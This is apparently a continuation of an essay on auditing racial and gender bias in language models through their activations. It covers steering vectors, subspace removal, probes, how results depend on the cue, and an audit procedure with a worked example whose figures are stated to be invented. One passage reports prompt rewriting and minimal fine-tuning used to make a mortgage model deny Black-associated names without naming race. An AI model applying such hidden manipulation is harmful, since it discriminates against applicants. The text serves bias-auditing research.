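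The effect may also not be proportional to the vector's strength. An activation with 40% of its length added in one direction is probably unlike anything the model computes for a real application, and later layers may handle it in ways that reveal little about ordinary inputs. Tripathy and Buckmann tested no strengths between 0 and 5, so they never tested the vector at its natural size. Measuring the gap at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 would show whether the large effects extend smoothly down to around that size.

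It's also unclear how much of μ reflects race. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features meant to be interpretable one at a time. None of the features that differed between the two groups had an evident connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race may be spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. The vector μ could also reflect other differences between the names, such as token count.

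The steering results support a narrower claim about vulnerability. Someone with access to the model's activations can change its mortgage decisions by adding a vector computed from names. If random vectors of equal length changed the decisions just as effectively, even that claim would have little to do with race.

### Removing a difference instead of adding one

To test whether a model uses a difference on ordinary inputs, researchers can remove the difference and see whether biased decisions become less biased. This requires a model that is biased to begin with.

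Nguyen and Tan had such a model. With their college admissions prompts, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of applicants with White-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names. They searched for a race subspace with distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

1. Take two applicants with different names and possibly different qualifications.
2. Record the model's decision for the second applicant's qualifications with the first applicant's name.
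3. Transplant the part of the activation in a candidate subspace from the first applicant's run into the second's.
4. Adjust the subspace to make the resulting decisions match the recorded ones, over many pairs.

The resulting subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. The search optimizes for reproducing a name's effect on the decision, so a high match rate doesn't prove that the subspace represents race itself. But the transplanted values come from real prompts at their natural size, which makes the test more informative about ordinary use than steering at 40 times that size.

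Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all racial groups. Acceptance rates in admissions moved to between 57.5% and 62.75% for all four groups. Nguyen and Tan's bias score, which is based on how much the decision varies across races for the same qualifications, fell by 57% in admissions and by 38% in a similar hiring task.

In a control experiment, deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace reduced the bias score to 0, the ideal score, because the model rejected every applicant. Deleting the race subspace worked well in admissions but also made the model reject every applicant in hiring. An auditor therefore needs to report acceptance rates alongside any measure of disparity.

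The subspace also depended on the format of the prompt. Intervening on a subspace learned from admissions prompts reduced bias in hiring without changing acceptance rates much. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace cut acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found directions that transferred better. They first showed that several models with little bias on simple hiring prompts became biased when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. For a direction *u* of length 1 that separates two groups, they apply

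*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of *u* · *h*. If the averages are 6 for one group and 2 for the other, every activation gets the value 4. The more common method of deleting the direction would set the value to 0, which might be far from anything the model normally computes. The edit applies to race and gender at every layer and token.

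Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short synthetic prompts and tested them on real résumés. After the edit, differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Georgetown's or that of Howard, a historically Black university. The edit probably didn't reduce bias by disrupting the model generally, because it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points in settings without bias.

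These results are good evidence that the directions influenced the models' hiring decisions, since removing ordinary variation along them removed most of the disparity. Gemma-3-12B, which Tripathy and Buckmann steered in the mortgage study, lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test after the edit, the most of the four models tested. Deleting the directions entirely severely impaired the Gemma-3 models but not Gemma-2 27B or Mistral Small 24B. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations are responsible. Equal-length random controls are especially important for a model this sensitive to intervention.

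### Steering within a calibrated range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose steering as a standard audit and try to keep it within a realistic range. They remove whatever gender or race signal the activation already has along the chosen direction, then add a controlled amount:

*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

Here *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, ρ is the existing signal relative to neutral text, and *v* is the vector scaled so that λ from −1 to 1 covers the range of signals found in a separate set of texts. The audit measures the model's output at 11 values of λ and fits a straight line, whose slope is the model's sensitivity to the attribute.

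In one test, four models predicted whether each of 1,000 loan applicants was a bad credit risk. The table gives the gender effect in percentage points. Negative values mean a lower predicted risk for women.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names used almost only by one gender | All names at least 60% one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −0.54 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −0.50 |
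| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −0.59 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.23 |

For Llama, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, but steering indicated a sizeable one, and strongly gendered names then produced an effect nearly as large. The names result confirms that the steering result is linked to decisions on real prompts, and the mortgage study lacks this kind of confirmation. Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering altered the influence of other facts, such as credit history. For the most important facts, the share of the variation in predictions that each explained changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names.

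The confirmation depends on a narrow set of names, though. When the set also included names that are only about 90% one gender, Llama's effect shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Names used almost exclusively by one gender may also differ from others in age, origin or frequency, so a placebo swap among them would be useful.

The results for race are harder to accept. Cyberey and colleagues derived their main race vector from texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, then asked models to decide whether a defendant should be convicted. Steering toward the Black end of the vector raised conviction rates in all four models, but stating that the defendant was Black instead of White lowered them in all four, by 6 to 15 points. Steering with a second race vector, built from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups, changed conviction rates in the same direction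 as the first. The size of the effect varied, from 19.7 points to 4.6 for a model trained on legal documents.

Cyberey and colleagues count this agreement between vectors in favour of steering, since the prompt-based tests contradicted each other. But two vectors can agree and still not describe what happens when a prompt mentions race. The prompt-based tests may have contradicted each other because dialect and an explicit label affect the models differently, in which case there is no single racial effect for either method to measure. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts used to calibrate the range of λ may not resemble those in a real audit. A loan application, for example, could carry a much weaker signal than a sentence written to express a gender stereotype.

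### Accurate encoding without use

A model can also represent groups accurately but make little use of that information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studies this in Mistral-7B, which researchers have used to simulate survey respondents. The paper covers 169 combinations of two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. It uses RSA to compare the distances between the model's internal representations of these groups with the distances between the groups' real answers in Pew Research Center surveys.

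The rank correlation between the two sets of distances reached about 0.6 at the best attention heads for some types of group, even after correction for choosing the best of 1,024. One head in layer 11 matched the survey data significantly for all six types. But replacing the respondent's whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error.

Robbani then swapped the outputs of all 32 attention heads in a layer between respondents, at the token that states the identity, to test whether the model's answer moved toward the real answers of the other group. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, one of the types that the model represented least accurately. The types it represented best showed no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. Accuracy and causal effect were not reliably related across the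 six types, though six is too few to estimate a relationship well.

The layer-11 head that matched the survey data for all six types was nevertheless a poor target for intervention. For respondents described by race and religion, swapping its output alone moved answers away from the other group's real answers on average, and in all 12 pairs it did worse than swapping a randomly chosen head. To test whether disruption alone explained this, Robbani inserted the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, which preserves its length but not its structure. The answers moved twice as far, but in no consistent direction. The movement away from the other group's answers therefore depended on a coherent identity vector, but it remained unclear whether that vector had to come from the paired respondent's group.

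Robbani also made the whole-layer swaps five times larger, and the answers moved away from the other group's real answers in all three types tested. For combinations of age and party, the swap at its natural size had moved answers toward the other group's real answers. Enlarging an internal difference can therefore reverse its effect, which is another reason not to infer a model's ordinary behaviour from steering at a strength of 40.

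The null results don't fully rule out an effect, because a model could store the same information in several layers, so that changing one of them has little effect. Robbani checked this for age and party by swapping two layers at once, which barely strengthened the effect, but did not do this for education and income, one of the types that the model represented most accurately. The causal tests also cover only one model and measure its answers by the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, so they don't show how much identity affects what the model writes in free text.

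## What an audit of bias can conclude from these measures

A report that a model is "internally biased" can be based on any of four claims. Each needs different evidence, and people tend to overstate each in a different way.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Common overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the attribute | A probe identifies the group from names absent from its training data, better than a classifier that sees only the text | The model uses the attribute |
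| The attribute moves activations more than a benign edit does | The distance exceeds the distances for a placebo swap and a matched paraphrase | The model treats one group worse |
| The movement has a consistent direction | The shift reappears with names that played no part in finding the direction | The direction is the model's concept of race, or its prejudice |
| The attribute changes decisions | Scores or decisions differ by group on realistic prompts, by more than a placebo swap would explain | The model is biased everywhere or, if nothing differs, fair everywhere |

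The distance between a model's internal representations of two counterfactual prompts can't show which one the model treats worse, because a distance has no sign. The direction of the difference does have a sign, but an auditor can relate it to approvals only by measuring how movement along that direction changes the model's score for approving.

Flip rates can hide an effect on decisions. *Instability Floors* (2026), which covers AI agents in medicine, points out that an effect adds only its square to the flip rate. Suppose a model that samples its answers approves an application 60% of the time under one name and 50% under another. Two runs with different names disagree 50% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Two runs with the same name disagree 48% of the time for the first name and 50% for the second, an average of 49%. The 10-point drop in approvals therefore raises the flip rate by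 only one point. The signed difference in approval rates shows the full 10 points, although opposite effects on different applications can cancel out.

Equal decisions on one test also don't establish equal treatment on another. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treated White-associated and Black-associated names equally. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied. It presented each one twice with the same finances, once from a neighborhood with many minority residents and once from a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income level. The same Llama model denied 54.7% of the applications from majority-Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from White neighborhoods.

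The prompts in the two studies differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues stated the neighborhood's minority percentage outright and gave no credit score, which may have made the model rely more on the neighborhood. They also used a chat format that the model was not trained on. An irrelevant field with a high or low percentage would have been a useful placebo. Still, an auditor who tested only names would have missed a very large gap.

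Outputs other than approvals and denials also matter. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But among the New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can't do much about, for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighborhoods and 7.7% of those from White ones.

None of these measures can show whether an effect is wrong. Yang and colleagues say their test measures sensitivity, not appropriateness, since a patient's sex is relevant to some diagnoses. In US mortgage lending, the law determines whether an effect of race is wrong.

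### Fair outputs and differing internals

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's decisions are equal but its activations differ. Alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and norms, often seems to produce this result. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) reports it for gender. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that demographic details shift a model's internal representation of a user's competence even where its behaviour hardly changes, and that intervening on this representation does change the behaviour. The paper concludes that output tests are necessary but may not be enough.

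Those who want internal tests argue that a new prompt, further training or an attack could make the hidden difference show up in the model's answers. They also argue that fair answers don't prevent bias when another program reads the model's representations directly, as in the résumé-ranking systems that Seshadri and colleagues tested. A model's representations can differ from its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models represented florists and nurses in ambiguous images as female but often called them male when forced to choose.

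Tripathy and Buckmann tried to make the difference appear in approvals by having a second model rewrite the underwriting instructions over several rounds. The rewrites were meant to lower approvals for Black-associated names while keeping approvals for White-associated names about the same. None of the resulting prompts mentioned race.

| Run | Does the prompt mention the applicant's name? | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
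|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two large gaps come from prompts with instructions to judge names, for example by how well a name and location fit an area's successful homeowners. A model could follow that instruction using only information about which names are common where. The gaps were much smaller for the other two prompts, which were about things like "professional pedigree". In a further test, training 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters was enough to make it deny applicants with Black-associated names. But the training explicitly rewarded those denials, so the test shows that the model can distinguish the names and that training very few parameters can remove its fairness. Training the model to reject an arbitrary set of White-associated names would show whether race is any easier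 to exploit than other differences between names.

On this evidence, they recommend "dual-layer testing", which adds internal tests to output tests. Regulators could, for instance, require vendors to show that adding a demographic difference vector to the activations doesn't systematically change decisions. I think this requirement would be a mistake, because a large enough vector of almost any kind may change decisions, and the easiest way to pass would be to stop the model from representing race.

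The opposing view is that a model can encode an attribute without using it or causing harm. A model needs to recognise names from minority groups in translation and search, and Tripathy and Buckmann themselves accept that demographic representations may serve legitimate purposes. Internal measures also don't reliably predict biased behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies and stronger ones in others. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), however, found that bias in a pre-trained model can carry over to later tasks, and it suggests that earlier studies may have missed this because they measured the two kinds of bias differently. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between gender stereotypes in LLaMA-2-Chat's internal vectors and in its outputs, which leaves about 70% of the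 variation unexplained. They found a weaker link in BERT.

### When representing race less makes bias worse

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report a case in which less internal representation of race went with more biased output. They asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and also asked them directly whether they agreed with such pairings. Alignment reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But it raised the share of stereotyped answers in the pairing task from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

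To find out how a smaller Llama 3 model represented "black" and "white", Sun and colleagues took the words' activations from the pairing prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or color. The aligned model's activations favoured "color", while the unaligned model's favoured neither strongly. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't represent race doesn't apply what it learned about avoiding racial bias. When they replaced the activations for the two words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial lowered the figure to 42.4%.

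These pairings may not be about people. When the prompt stated that the words were colors, the rate was almost the same (93.6%), so the model may associate the color black with negative words. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. The drop towards 50% could also come from any disruption that made the pairings more random. But fine-tuning only the early layers cut agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%, which random answers wouldn't explain. These results all come from one model family and one ambiguous pair of words.

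Even so, the result complicates scoring models by their internal divergence. If a smaller difference between groups counted as fairer, the aligned model could score better on the prompts where its answers were more stereotyped.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether a model's stereotypes can be removed without impairing its ability to recognize race and gender from names. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race or gender to names, where there is a right answer, and to professions, where any strong pattern is a stereotype. Using sparse autoencoders, they switched off the features that contributed most to the model's answers about names. Racial stereotyping of professions fell by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly.

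Other ways of choosing the features did much worse. Switching off features that both contributed to the answer and were active for a particular group could raise racial stereotyping by over 95%. Another choice reduced accuracy on names by 14.5%. Even the best intervention for race had uneven effects, reducing stereotyping for engineers but increasing it for janitors and carpenters. The measure of bias is also debatable, because it treats an equal split of each profession among four racial groups as ideal, and the task involves no decision about a person. Still, the results suggest that recognising a group and stereotyping it are partly separate inside this model, so a probe that detects recognition of a group is poor evidence that the model stereotypes it.

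I think an internal difference justifies running more output tests but not failing a model. Auditors can use it to choose what to test, such as other cues, borderline applications or unusual instructions. Output tests revealed both the 20-point gap by neighborhood and the bias that Karvonen and Marks found when they made hiring prompts more realistic.

### The result depends on how the prompt signals the attribute

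If an internal or external test uses names to signal race, its result may not hold when race is signalled in another way. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in requests to three models for medical, legal and salary advice: first names, explicit labels, earlier conversations, and African American Vernacular English.

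Different lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, although the lists hardly overlapped. The effects of names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, while the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49. Overall, answers were more alike for Black and White users signalled by the same kind of cue (0.98) than for users of the same group signalled by different kinds (0.66).

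The direction of the group difference also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Tonneau and colleagues took the majority direction among the cues as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority direction isn't known to be correct. Names rarely departed from the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race.

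Part of the explanation is that models barely detect some cues. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama-3.1-8B identified 99.4% of Black users from explicit labels, 14.5% from dialect and at most 11.2% from names. But these guesses are behaviour, and Tonneau and colleagues warn against treating them as direct evidence of internal representations. In another model, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could decode race from surnames very accurately. A cue can also change a model's answers without leading it to guess the user's race. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the wording itself.

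For activations, the auditor can compute a separate difference vector for each cue and report the cosines between them. To estimate how high these cosines could get, the auditor can split the names into two halves and compare the vectors from each half. If the halves had a cosine of 0.9 but the name and dialect vectors had a cosine of only 0.2, the auditor would have little basis for describing a single race direction. Changing the dialect also rewords most of the prompt, so the dialect comparison needs a heavily reworded paraphrase as its baseline.

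Explicit labels have a different problem. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, filled sentence templates with racial labels and asked a range of models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Many models wrongly rated sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects hostility, and point instead to what linguists call markedness. American texts usually mention race only when someone isn't White, so "a White cartoonist" sounds odder than "a Black cartoonist". This explanation is untested, because a proper test would require training a model on text that labels everyone consistently, but they found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality.

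The same oddness could affect a difference vector built from "White person" and "Black person". Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version with no label, such as "a cartoonist". The auditor could then measure how far each label moves the activations from the unlabelled version. A model may assume that an unlabelled person is White, however, so that version isn't neutral either.

### A procedure for an audit

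The following steps put the earlier controls in order.

1. Write down the claim, the smallest difference that would matter, and every choice that could affect the result: the model version, the layers, the exact token, the measures and the tests. If the layer has to come from the data, choose it with names and applications that won't appear in the final test.
2. Build at least four versions of each application: the original, a targeted swap, a placebo swap and a matched paraphrase. Add a second kind of cue if possible. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency department triage, is a useful model for this. It changes a patient's gender while keeping the name, and separately replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name associated with Black women. It also submits 500 cases twice, unchanged, to measure how often identical prompts get different answers.
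3. For each version, compute the relative distance from the original and the movement along a direction estimated from other names. Report the difference from each baseline with an interval that treats names, not applications, as the independent units. CKA can be added to detect rearrangement, but it can't replace the direction, because it ignores a shift shared by all applications.
4. Correct for every layer, attribute and comparison tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Agarwal and colleagues used, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.
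5. Run a causal test at the layer chosen in advance. Change the activation by the amount that real prompts produce, and compare the effect with those of random and placebo vectors of equal length. Exchange the answer letters, and check that the model still gives valid answers.
6. Compare all of this with the outputs, including the approval rate, the gap between the scores for approval and denial, and any reasons the model gives.

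The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

At a 0.05 level, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest of *m* *p*-values is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and reports the *k* smallest as findings. With six tests and *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04, 0.3 and 0.6, it reports the first three, since 0.021 is below 0.025 and 0.04 is above 0.033. Bonferroni would report only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg is more sensitive, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one false finding.

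### A worked example with invented figures

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests a mortgage model for effects of race and gender at layers 16, 24 and 32, at the token from which the model produces its answer. The auditor chooses layer 24 for the causal test and sets 2 percentage points as the smallest difference in approval rates that would matter.

For race, the auditor prepares 60 sets of three names, two White-associated and one Black-associated, matched for frequency and number of tokens. The auditor uses 20 sets only to estimate the race direction, and uses each of the other 40 on 15 applications, for a total of 600. The original has one White-associated name, the placebo has the other, and the targeted version has the Black-associated name. A paraphrase keeps the original name.

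Three internal comparisons at three layers for two attributes make 18 tests, so each interval has a confidence level of 99.7% instead of 95%. The two output measures for two attributes make four more tests, with intervals at 98.75%. The table gives the results for race, with the internal ones from layer 24. Distances and shifts are percentages of the activations' length.

| Measure | Estimate | Interval |
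|---|---|---|
| Distance: race swap minus paraphrase | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Distance: race swap minus placebo swap | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| Shift along the race direction: race swap minus placebo swap | 0.38 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| Gap between the scores for approval and denial: race swap minus placebo swap | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.03 |
| Approval rate: race swap minus placebo swap | −0.3 points | −1.6 to 0.9 points |

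The race swap clearly moves the activations further than a paraphrase does, but not clearly further than the placebo does, so the excess over the paraphrase may only reflect a change of person. The consistent shift is much easier to detect directly than through the total distance, because it adds so little to that distance.

For the causal test, the auditor sets the placebo version's position along the race direction to the targeted version's value. This lowers the gap by 0.05 on average. Equally large changes along 200 random directions and 200 placebo directions shift the gap by between −0.03 and 0.03. When the auditor swaps the answer letters, the change along the race direction still lowers the gap by 0.04, and the combined probability of A and B stays above 99%.

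The finding could read as follows:

In 600 test applications, replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction, beyond the effect of a placebo change to another White-associated name. The total shift was not clearly larger than the placebo shift. Reproducing the consistent shift at its natural size lowered the model's score for approval slightly, but by more than any of 400 control directions did. Approval rates were 40.7% for Black-associated names and 41.0% for the placebo names. The data rule out a difference of 2 percentage points, the smallest we had agreed to treat as important, but not a difference of 1 point. These results apply to this model version and prompt, and to race signalled by first names.

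The lower score may still cause harm. If 5% of applications have a gap between 0 and 1, spread evenly, a shift of −0.07 would turn about 0.35% of all applications from approval to denial. That is about 2 of the 600 in this test, or 350 in 100,000. Six hundred applications are too few to confirm an effect of that size, so the sensible next step is to test many more close to the threshold. The auditor might also reconsider the 2-point limit.

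### Without access to the activations

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers can't measure distances or difference vectors between activations, train probes, compute CKA, or swap and steer activations. However many prompts they send, they can't tell a model that doesn't represent the applicant's race from one that represents it but doesn't use it in its answers.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can still use targeted swaps, placebo swaps, paraphrases and multiple cues. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the possible answers, the auditor can also measure the gap between approval and denial. Many providers don't, and Yang and colleagues note that their most sensitive measures are then unavailable. The auditor can instead estimate the approval probability by sampling many answers to each prompt, but detecting small shifts takes a lot of samples.

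Substitutes for the activations can mislead. Running the prompts through a separate text encoder measures that encoder's representations rather than the audited model's. Asking the model to classify an applicant's race produces another output, not a measurement of its activations. Tripathy and Buckmann found opposite steering patterns in Gemma and Qwen, so an openly available model may not behave like the one under audit. The auditor could send the prompts and analysis code to the developer to run, but would have to trust that the developer ran them on the model that customers use.
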